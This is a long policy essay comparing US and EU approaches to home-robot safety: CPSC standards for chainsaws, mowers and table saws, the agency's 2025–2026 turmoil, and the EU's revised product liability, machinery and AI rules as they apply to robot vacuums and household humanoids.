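US emergency departments still treated roughly 23,000 chainsaw injuries a year between 2009 and 2013. That total includes every kind of chainsaw accident, and without a comparable count of kickback injuries from before the standard, it does not show how many kickback injuries the standard prevented.

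### The mower blade

In the 1970s, the blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year. The CPSC issued a mandatory standard for these mowers in 1979. Since 1982, it has required blades to stop within three seconds of the user releasing the handle, so the blade should have stopped by the time the user walks round to clear wet grass from the chute.

Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, drafted the original proposal for the lawn mower standard under an early procedure that let outside groups offer to write standards. Manufacturers challenged the final rule in court. In *Southland Mower Co. v. CPSC* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the blade-stop requirement but rejected applying a foot-protection test to the discharge chute because the agency had too little evidence for it. In 1981, Congress made the CPSC accept some cheaper designs that stop the engine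 along with the blade.

This is the clearest case of a general agency imposing a specific safety device across an industry. However, the CPSC issued the rule two years before it had to defer to voluntary standards and choose the least burdensome requirement, so the rule would have been harder to adopt after 1981.

The 1979 mower rule does not cover robot mowers, because it applies only to machines that an operator normally guides while walking behind them. The CPSC can already recall a robot mower that cuts somebody's foot, and it could write a separate standard. Until it does, the only American standard for the robot's blades is voluntary. If the 1979 rule had required the blade to stop before a hand or foot could touch it, without mentioning a handle, it might have covered both kinds of mower.

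### Twenty-two years of table saws

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it, often with fingers close by. In April 2003, Stephen Gass and others associated with the company SawStop petitioned the CPSC to require a system like the one they had invented. According to CPSC staff, the saw detects the human body electrically, and a brake stops the blade and moves it beneath the table. SawStop's saws have been on sale in the US since 2004.

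The agency formally began rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. The revised version, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), would allow a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, which stands in for a finger, as the probe approaches the blade at one metre per second. The staff started from 4 millimetres, which UL, an American standards organisation, treats as the boundary between a simple cut and a complex one, and subtracted half a millimetre because the probe has no outer layer of skin. In their tests, a SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a rival saw from Bosch cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

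Most manufacturers preferred better guards. Since 2010, the voluntary standard for table saws has required a modular guard, which comes in separate pieces and improves on the old design, but injuries hardly changed. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, and amputations went from 3,500 to 3,400. Over those twelve years, there were an estimated 367,000 injuries, including nearly 50,000 amputations. Injuries per 10,000 saws in use fell from 34.7 to 29.9, but the CPSC found no statistically significant trend.

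The main problem was that people removed the guards, often to see the blade better or to make certain kinds of cuts. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analysed 299 accidents between 2007 and 2015. About 35% involved saws with modular guards, and more than half of those users had removed the guard before the accident. The standard clearly did not solve the problem, but the new guards may still have helped. Old saws stay in workshops for years, the trend analysis did not account for changes in how people used their saws, and a 2017 study suggested that the risk might be lower on saws with the newer guards.

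In 2015 and 2016, UL's standards committee voted on proposed requirements for a finger-saving system. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but both failed.

Liability law also did not settle whether table saws need a system like SawStop's, which stops the blade when it touches skin. Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer in Massachusetts, badly injured his hand in 2005 on a $179 Ryobi table saw that his employer had bought. The saw had no guard on it at the time. His lawyers argued that the design was defective because it lacked such a system, although the voluntary standard had never required one. Stephen Gass, SawStop's inventor, testified for him. A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million in 2010 in *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, and a federal appeals court upheld the award the next year.

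Yet most of the industry kept selling saws without the brake. Manufacturers won other table saw cases before juries, and a $1.5 million verdict is small compared with the cost of redesigning a whole range of cheap saws. The CPSC considered the total cost of the injuries large enough to justify a redesign, but manufacturers paid only a small part of it.

The CPSC estimated in 2023 that its proposed table saw rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments. It put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. But *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the manufacturers' Power Tool Institute, predicts that prices would more than double and that small manufacturers might close. It also argues that voluntary standards are working. If they are, the law requires the CPSC to rely on them.

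The manufacturers' best argument was that a mandatory standard might force them to buy patent licences from SawStop, the company that had asked for the standard. After Bosch launched a saw with a different mechanism, SawStop persuaded the US International Trade Commission to block its import in 2017. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* adds that Gass gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators to try to have the technology required there. The patent objection had weakened by 2023 because two of the patents had expired. SawStop later offered to give up another if the rule took effect.

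The Federal Trade Commission recommended against the rule. The National Consumers League protested the recommendation and put the cost of table saw injuries to society at more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, as manufacturers had wanted. Any future action would need a new proposal, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). SawStop has belonged to a German group since 2017, and Feldman objected to rules that, in the words of the CPSC announcement, "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors".

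More than 22 years passed between the petition and the withdrawal. The statute gives the CPSC 60 days after proposing a rule to issue or withdraw it, though the agency can extend the deadline for good cause. The 2017 proposal was open for more than eight years.

### Why the results differed

| | Chainsaw | Walk-behind mower | Table saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Chain brake, low-kickback chain | Blade stops within three seconds of release | Modular guard, or a brake on some models |
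| Works without the user's cooperation | Mostly | Yes, unless the user defeats the control | Guard no, brake yes |
| Available to every maker | Yes | Yes | Guard yes, brake restricted by patents |
| Outcome | Voluntary standard, mid-1980s | Mandatory standard, in force since 1982 | Voluntary guard standard; the CPSC withdrew the brake rule in 2025 |

The table saw standard relied on users to keep a guard in place even when it got in their way. Many did not, so manufacturers' compliance did little to protect them. Chain brakes and mower blades that stop by themselves don't rely on users in this way. When the CPSC judges a voluntary standard, it therefore has to find out both what share of manufacturers follow it and whether the protection still works in people's homes.

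Cost and control of the technology also mattered. Chainsaw manufacturers could choose among several devices, while table saw manufacturers faced an expensive redesign and a competitor with strong patents. A committee that needs broad agreement will rarely adopt a requirement that most of its industry members expect to lose money on.

The threat of a CPSC rule probably also explains part of the difference. Chainsaw manufacturers wrote their standard while the agency was considering a rule. Table saw manufacturers faced the same threat, but as years passed without a rule, they had less reason to fear one. Three cases cannot show which of these causes mattered most, especially since the chainsaw and table saw differ in nearly all of them. But the cases are evidence against the idea that industry will adopt any safety device whose social benefits exceed its cost.

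### Standards for vacuums, mowers and humanoids

Committees have already done much of the standard-writing for simple home robots. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the main international standards for household appliances, the IEC 60335 series. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for robots more generally, and UL publishes a standard for robots outside factories.

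| Standard | Machines covered | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60335-2-2 | Vacuum cleaners, including robots | Protection against electric shock, overheating, fire and moving parts | Published |
| IEC 60335-2-107 | Robot mowers | Blades stop if someone lifts or tips the mower; tests with probes that represent parts of the body | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Risk assessment, safe design, protective devices, warnings | 2014 edition published; new edition awaiting final approval in September 2026 |
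| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Protection against fire, shock and mechanical hazards | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance | Safety requirements still in preparation | Unpublished in September 2026, with no announced date |

The mower standard resembles the chainsaw standard in the ways that matter. It covers a few known dangers, a laboratory can test for each, and the sensors work without the owner's help. Any competent maker can fit a lift sensor. The voluntary system looks well suited to robot mowers and vacuums, though the evidence so far is about its design rather than injuries.

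ISO 13482 is closer to what a household humanoid needs. Its 2014 edition lists hazards such as battery charging, loss of stability and contact with people. The maker has to assess each one and reduce the risk by changing the design if possible, then by adding protective devices, and only then by warning the user. This method suits an unfamiliar machine better than a fixed list of tests, but it leaves much to the maker's judgement, so two companies could assess the same kitchen accident differently and both claim to follow the standard.

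Older standards can mostly rely on cutting the power after a fault, but this does not make a two-legged robot safe. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover such robots, but its title limits it to industrial ones, so it will not directly cover home robots even after publication. A committee for household robots could still borrow its tests.

According to Le Fil Robotique's summary of a September 2026 guide for the French trade publication *Robot Magazine*, none of the five ISO texts the guide examined as relevant to humanoids and legged robots had appeared in final form. The delay also affects Europe, where the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and no harmonised standard fully covers a walking humanoid. In the US, no voluntary standard specific to household humanoids can yet stop the CPSC from writing a rule.

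*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also concluded that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. In an interview summarised in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says he thinks humanoid companies are about a decade behind driverless car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in this view, but Cass's description of a home full of children, pets and half-hidden objects shows why a few laboratory tests may not be enough.

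The history of table saws gives some grounds for optimism about humanoids. A speed limit in a robot's software is much harder for an owner to remove than a blade guard that unscrews, and once a company has written the limit, it can add it to every robot at little cost. But the company can also change the limit after the test, so a standard for humanoids would have to specify which updates require a new test, which standards for chain brakes never had to do.

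### The CPSC since 2025

Voluntary standards work better when makers believe the regulator might act, so the condition of the CPSC matters even to people who dislike mandatory rules. Congress meant the agency to be fairly independent of the president. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three members may belong to one party, and the statute allows the president to remove members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

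President Donald Trump removed CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. A federal judge reinstated them, but only briefly. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. According to CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), the ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials from removal. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the CPSC removals in September and the judge closed the case on 30 November. A president can now replace commissioners whose decisions he dislikes.

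The agency also had only one member, Feldman, for about a year after Douglas Dziak resigned in August 2025, which left the commission without a quorum. Before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to delegate almost all of the commission's authority to the chairman. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements* (2026) notes that no court has decided whether the delegation was lawful. Feldman withdrew the table saw proposal while he was the only member.

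The Senate confirmed two new CPSC commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026. The commission regained its quorum when Lorenze took office on 8 September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). At their hearing, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), Lorenze promised to keep pace with risks from new technologies and connected devices, and Sessions mentioned the growing range of new products entering homes. Thirty-one consumer and safety groups opposed both nominees because they wanted a politically balanced commission.

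People disagree about how well the CPSC now works. Lorenze, who had been its executive director since March 2025, told senators that average monthly recalls had risen by 73% in that time and takedowns by 208%. The agency also reports that its inspector general has credited Feldman with improving its management. But Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that after more than a year of cuts, former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. Both accounts could be true. Recall totals don't measure expertise, and an agency can remove many more products with familiar faults while losing the engineers it would need to judge an unfamiliar machine.

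The Trump administration has also proposed moving the CPSC into the Department of Health and Human Services. Keller and Heckman's *And Then There Was One* explains that an assistant secretary would replace the commission. Greenberg Traurig's *Recent Developments at the Consumer Product Safety Commission* notes that the move would require an act of Congress. The CPSC was still a separate agency when its new members arrived. Its powers over recalls and standards could survive the move, but an official inside a large department would decide when to use them.

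Even without a merger, the quorum could lapse. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, but he may stay for up to a year without a new appointment. If he leaves and nobody fills any of the empty seats, Sessions and Lorenze can act as a quorum for only six months.

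## The case for rewriting general product law for software and AI

Product law developed around machines that stop changing when they leave the factory, but the seller of a connected robot can change how the robot behaves long after the safety tests and the sale. Some legislators and lawyers therefore want to keep general law but drop the assumption that a product is complete when the customer takes it home. They would apply the same new rules to thermostats, phone apps and humanoids instead of writing a separate act for robots.

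Part of their argument is that rules helping people prove what went wrong inside a machine should lead to safer designs as well as more compensation. In the earlier blade guard example, the maker saves money by fitting the guard once more than half of victims bring successful claims.

The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old law applied only to products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a robot first supplied on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026, but many summaries still give the old date.

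A maker places a product on the market when it first supplies that product in the EU for distribution or use. A robot vacuum that reached a German retailer in November stays under the old rules even if someone buys it at Christmas. Both the old and new rules will remain in use for years.

### Software, updates and learning

Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 law. The new directive lists software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials, whether the code is stored in the robot or runs on a remote server. People who write free, open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a robot is liable for the robot.

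The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A cloud service that turns spoken commands into movements would qualify. It is less clear whether a human operator who steers the robot through a headset is part of such a service.

Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, either directly or through somebody else. A court normally judges a product as it was on the day it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control, the court judges it as it was on the day that control ends. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the cause was within the manufacturer's control and was software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety.

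If a humanoid's maker sends out an update in the robot's second year that makes it grip too hard, the maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, though it might be able to under the American Restatement.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to go on learning affects its safety. This partly answers Ian Stewart's question about which design is at issue when a robot keeps learning. The claimant must still show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Surprising behaviour alone does not make it defective. What people are entitled to expect depends on what the public can reasonably demand, so a company cannot lower the standard simply by warning buyers that its robot often falls over.

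Makers keep some protection. Releasing a better model or update, such as a vacuum with an added sensor, does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a connected robot, that time includes the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so the maker has to keep up with research on its robots' weaknesses after selling them.

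The emphasis on control could perversely encourage companies to abandon old models early, or to sell cheap ones that nobody can update, because a company that gives up its ability to update a robot also ends most of these duties. EU cybersecurity law limits this for security flaws, but it does not require companies to keep improving, for example, a robot's balance.

### What people can claim for

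A person can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage, such as a phobia diagnosed in a child after a robot fell on them. Only people, not companies, have this right, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim.

The new directive removes the old law's exclusion of the first €500 of property damage, so the owner of a €200 vase can sue if a defective robot vacuum breaks it. Few people would go to court over so small a loss, but the directive also lets others sue on behalf of people who have been harmed, which makes small claims more worth pursuing if the same fault has broken thousands of vases. As in most American states, product liability does not cover damage to the defective robot itself.

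The directive adds the destruction or corruption of data as a new kind of damage. If a faulty robot corrupts the family photographs on a home server, the owner can claim compensation, as long as the files were not for professional use. A leak does not qualify, because it copies the data without destroying or corrupting it. A guest whom a robot has filmed in the bathroom would mostly have to rely on EU data protection law, which the directive does not change.

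Under Article 15, companies cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. This includes terms that owners accept without reading when they install the robot's app.

### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. In many European countries, claimants have had little power to obtain a company's internal records, which American litigants get routinely. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. In a case about a robot, the company might have to disclose sensor logs, test results and a list of updates.

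The court must limit a disclosure order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, since raw sensor readings would be useless to most claimants. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty to disclose goes beyond its existing court procedure, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Companies can also obtain evidence from claimants, so a robot's owner may have to hand over footage from a kitchen camera.

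If the evidence still leaves gaps, the court can presume part of the case.

| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
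| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the American inference that helps an owner whose vacuum catches fire on its dock. The presumption for breaches of mandatory safety requirements ties liability to safety law, so claimants have less to rely on where safety law has gaps. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption.

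The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for learned software, because even an expert with all the records may be unable to say why a robot let go of a pan. The rule may help less than it seems to in countries such as Ireland, where civil claimants ordinarily win by showing that their account is more likely than not, because they would have to show much the same thing to get the presumption. German judges ordinarily need to be convinced that a fact is true, so a test of likelihood would make a claimant's case easier to prove there.

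### Who pays, and for how long

The manufacturer is liable for the whole robot. The maker of a defective component, including software, is liable too if the manufacturer approved its use. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and dispatches the robot is liable. A shop becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads customers to think it is the seller.

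When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A robot's manufacturer can agree with a small software firm not to pass the cost on to it. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's own fault can. If a hacker uses a security defect to make a humanoid hit somebody who was not at fault, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount.

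A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as its manufacturer. This could affect businesses that refurbish old humanoids with new software. An owner who modifies a robot for private use does not count as its manufacturer.

The directive does not require makers to carry insurance. If every liable company is bankrupt, a member state may compensate victims from a fund, but it does not have to create one. A new robot company with few assets could therefore leave victims with a valid claim but no compensation, unless they can sue a solvent importer or supplier.

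A victim has three years to sue, counted from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years. Someone hurt in 2038 by a bad update to a robot from 2027 would probably be too late to sue, even if the maker still controlled the software, unless the update was a substantial modification or a court treated it as a separate product.

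### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that many were late in preparing their legislation.

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
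| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

According to Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria, Germany's parliament passed its new liability law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December its government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky thinks the new liability law matters more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act does.

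If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where possible, but the wording of a 1980s statute does not always allow this.

Member states may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive unless it allows them to. It does allow them to hold companies liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland will continue to do so, which could matter for robots whose learned behaviour surprises even their designers. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had proposed making it easier to qualify for the presumption based on excessive difficulty. The directive does not expressly allow that, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are lawful.

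### Duties after sale

Liability law applies only after an accident, so the EU has also revised its safety laws. The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks that more specific EU safety laws don't. It lists cybersecurity and the ability to learn among the factors to consider when judging a product's safety. Osborne Clarke explains that a consumer robot must stay safe throughout its intended life, and that some member states can fine companies a percentage of their turnover for serious breaches. Manufacturers must also report serious accidents to the authorities through an EU website.

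The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital parts. A hacker can use a robot vacuum to spy on a household, but one who takes over a humanoid also controls 30 kg of machinery near people. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send fuller details within 72 hours.

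Most of the act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. They require manufacturers to assess security risks before sale and supply security updates afterwards. Fines can reach 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke. For a company with €2 billion in sales, that is €50 million, well above the CPSC's cap for a related series of violations. Breaking the rules can also help a victim in court, because the directive's presumption of a defect extends to breaches of cybersecurity rules meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered.

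### The Machinery Regulation and household appliances

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides give 14 January, the date before a 2023 correction. The regulation sets safety requirements for machines in general, but an annex lists some machines that need stricter conformity assessment. Part B of the annex, a short list, includes chainsaws.

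An outside body must take part in assessing each of the six categories in Part A, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Most are familiar workshop hazards such as vehicle lifts. The new categories cover both safety components and systems built into machines, if they use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

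The outside body has to assess only the system that performs the safety function. If a humanoid learns to recognise people and stop before touching them, the learned stop is a safety function, but its skill at folding shirts is not. A company could avoid the outside assessment by using a learned model for the chores and fixed code to limit the robot's force and speed. That might well be safer, because engineers can test a fixed limit more thoroughly than a learned one.

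The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A company may argue that a model it trained in the laboratory and froze before sale does not evolve, even if the company replaces it with a newly trained one every month. Regulators could reply that the robot's behaviour changes either way.

Other requirements apply to machines outside the annex too. Makers must assess dangers that could foreseeably arise as a machine's behaviour evolves. A self-evolving machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A maker can easily define these for a robot mower, but the definition for a humanoid meant to do any chore in any room could be so wide that it restricts very little.

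However, a household humanoid may not count as machinery. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is clearly such an appliance. The European Commission's guidance on the older machinery law reserved the exception for housekeeping jobs such as cleaning, cooking and washing, and treated garden machines as machinery, so robot mowers should fall under the new regulation. A humanoid that vacuums and loads the dishwasher does housekeeping jobs, but the drafters are unlikely to have had a walking machine in mind when they wrote the exception.

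If a humanoid robot counts as an appliance, the Radio Equipment Directive governs its physical safety as well as its radio. The directive requires products to be safe but lets the maker assess physical safety without an outside body, so a company could have a commercial reason to present a humanoid as an appliance.

If humanoids count as machinery, the European Union can tighten the rules for them without a new act. The Commission can add a category of machine to the annex after weighing the likelihood and severity of harm. One ground for putting a seriously risky machine in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The Commission must consider accident data for at least the previous four years. Such data hardly exist for household humanoids, but it can also use reports of near misses and known defects. The Commission could therefore make a targeted rule for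 humanoids under general law.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI-based safety components of products among these systems. In general, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if a product law listed in the Act's Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it.

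The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the European Union's AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of its articles apply to those in Section B, which already included cars, and any detailed AI requirements have to come from the product's own law.

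*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason for the change, which was that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to the same machine might cause overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a machine's maker will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Omnibus instead gives the Commission power to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission does so, a humanoid that counts as machinery will not have to meet any of the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems, though from 20 January 2027 it will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems.

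The Radio Equipment Directive stayed in Section A, where the high-risk duties now begin in August 2028. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this is 12 months later than planned. These duties will probably not apply to ordinary robot vacuums. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, such as software that plans the shortest cleaning route, unless its failure would endanger people. It also clarifies that a product does not become high-risk merely because an outside body must test it for radio interference.

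A humanoid's control software could endanger people. But if the humanoid is a household appliance, no outside body has to assess its physical safety, so its AI would probably not be high-risk under the product rules. The company could then sell it in the EU based on its own safety assessment. The company would still be liable for defects, and authorities could still order a recall.

The table below shows how these laws apply to a chainsaw without a network connection, a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi and a household humanoid.

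| EU law | Chainsaw | Robot vacuum | Household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes, including software and updates | Yes, including software and updates |
| General Product Safety Regulation | For risks that other safety laws leave out | The same | The same |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, with an outside assessment if the maker departs from harmonised standards | No, because it is a household appliance | Uncertain; if yes, with an outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
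| Radio Equipment Directive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | No | Probably not | Not directly if it is machinery; probably not if it is an appliance |

The chainsaw's legal position is much clearer than the humanoid's, even though more of these laws cover the humanoid. The chainsaw is listed and has its own harmonised standards, which the humanoid still lacks. Supporters of general law can reply that the Commission could settle most of the uncertainty by publishing guidance on the word "appliance".

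### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims for harm from AI that falls outside product liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

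When the European Parliament debated AI rules on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed over whether to revive the withdrawn liability proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. She wants a liability act that also covers how companies develop and test AI.

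Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. On that view, legislators should see how the existing rules work before adding more.

Neither argument fits home robots very well. A robot that catches fire already exposes its manufacturer to strict liability, as van Sparrentak's charger would. The withdrawn law would have mattered more for claims against others, such as a care agency that carelessly puts a humanoid to work beside a steep staircase, or for harm the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Kokalari's rulebook, the AI Act, does not compensate people injured by robots, and her own package stopped most of its high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. The Product Liability Directive is the better reason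 to think victims of defective home robots can manage without the withdrawn law.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old product liability law, and Britain kept the act after leaving the EU. Software built into a robot causes few problems under the act, because the robot is a product and bad code can make it defective. Updates are harder, because a maker has a defence if the defect did not exist when the maker supplied the robot.

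The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, has not made final recommendations in its review of product liability, but Osborne Clarke thinks it may propose changes like the EU's. In 2025, the government consulted on whether to recognise the EU's new machinery requirements or introduce equivalent ones.

According to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland still follows some EU product law, so it has to implement the new Product Liability Directive by the same deadline as EU countries. Once it does, someone in Belfast injured by a bad robot update will have a better claim than someone in Liverpool with the same injury from the same robot.

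In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about quality and unreasonably dangerous defects. A business that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system. Developers could not use contract terms to escape liability, and states could still give people stronger protection.

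The bill would probably change less for home robots than for chatbots, because a robot is already a product under state law. It could still help someone sue the separate company that wrote the robot's control software. The bill has no duty to disclose evidence like the EU's, but American claimants have less need for one because they can already demand a company's records through ordinary court procedure. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so Hawley or another member would have to reintroduce it.

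## The case for rules written specifically for home robots

Even under its revised laws, the EU may let a company sell a walking household robot based on the company's own safety assessment. The United States has no mandatory safety standard for such a robot. People who want targeted rules think a legislature or regulator should fill these gaps before humanoids become common, and few of them are asking for a law on robot vacuum cleaners.

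### A heavy machine near children

Ordinary appliances have some of the hazards of a household humanoid, but it is hard to think of one that has them all. A washing machine is heavier than 1X's NEO but stays in one place. A robot vacuum moves around by itself but is light, and a chainsaw needs somebody to hold it. NEO is heavy, walks around the house and can pick up a kettle.

A stop button, which safety rules tend to require on workshop machines, could do harm on a two-legged robot. If a frightened owner pressed it while the robot was carrying soup downstairs, the robot might fall.

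A humanoid may also work around people who cannot protect themselves. A toddler may hang on its arm or run up behind it, and a push that a healthy adult would hardly notice could break an elderly person's hip. Warnings do little to protect either, since a toddler can't read them and a frail person may not be able to step out of the way.

Liability law covers these hazards in principle, but it works slowly. The jury's verdict in Carlos Osorio's table saw case came about five years after his injury. Suppose a company sells 1,000 humanoids in its first year and doubles its sales every year, and a design flaw injures somebody almost at once. If the first verdict also takes five years, the company will have sold 31,000 robots with the same flaw by then.

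Most companies would fix a known flaw long before a verdict, and the CPSC could seek a recall, but both usually act only after somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt. Supporters of targeted rules think that is too late when the hazard is as easy to foresee as a 30 kg machine falling on a child.

A targeted rule can name a hazard and require a test for it. These examples are invented.

| Hazard | Possible requirement | Possible test |
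|---|---|---|
| The robot falls when it loses power | It lowers itself to the floor first | Cut the main battery while it walks, climbs and carries a load |
| It pushes or squeezes somebody | Its force stays below a limit for each part of the body | Press its arms and hands against a dummy with force sensors |
| A remote operator loses the connection | It stops and puts down whatever it is holding | Block the network in the middle of a chore |
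| An update changes its behaviour | The maker repeats the safety tests before releasing the update | Run the same tests on the new software |

Standards for factory robots that work beside people already limit force, but researchers derived many of those limits from the pain thresholds of adult volunteers. A household rule would need lower limits for children. It could also require an independent laboratory to repeat measurements that companies now make themselves, such as 1X's head injury score.

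Few humanoids are in homes, so this argument has to rest on what they could do rather than what they have done. It is weaker for robot vacuums, which can do much less and have been on sale for more than twenty years.

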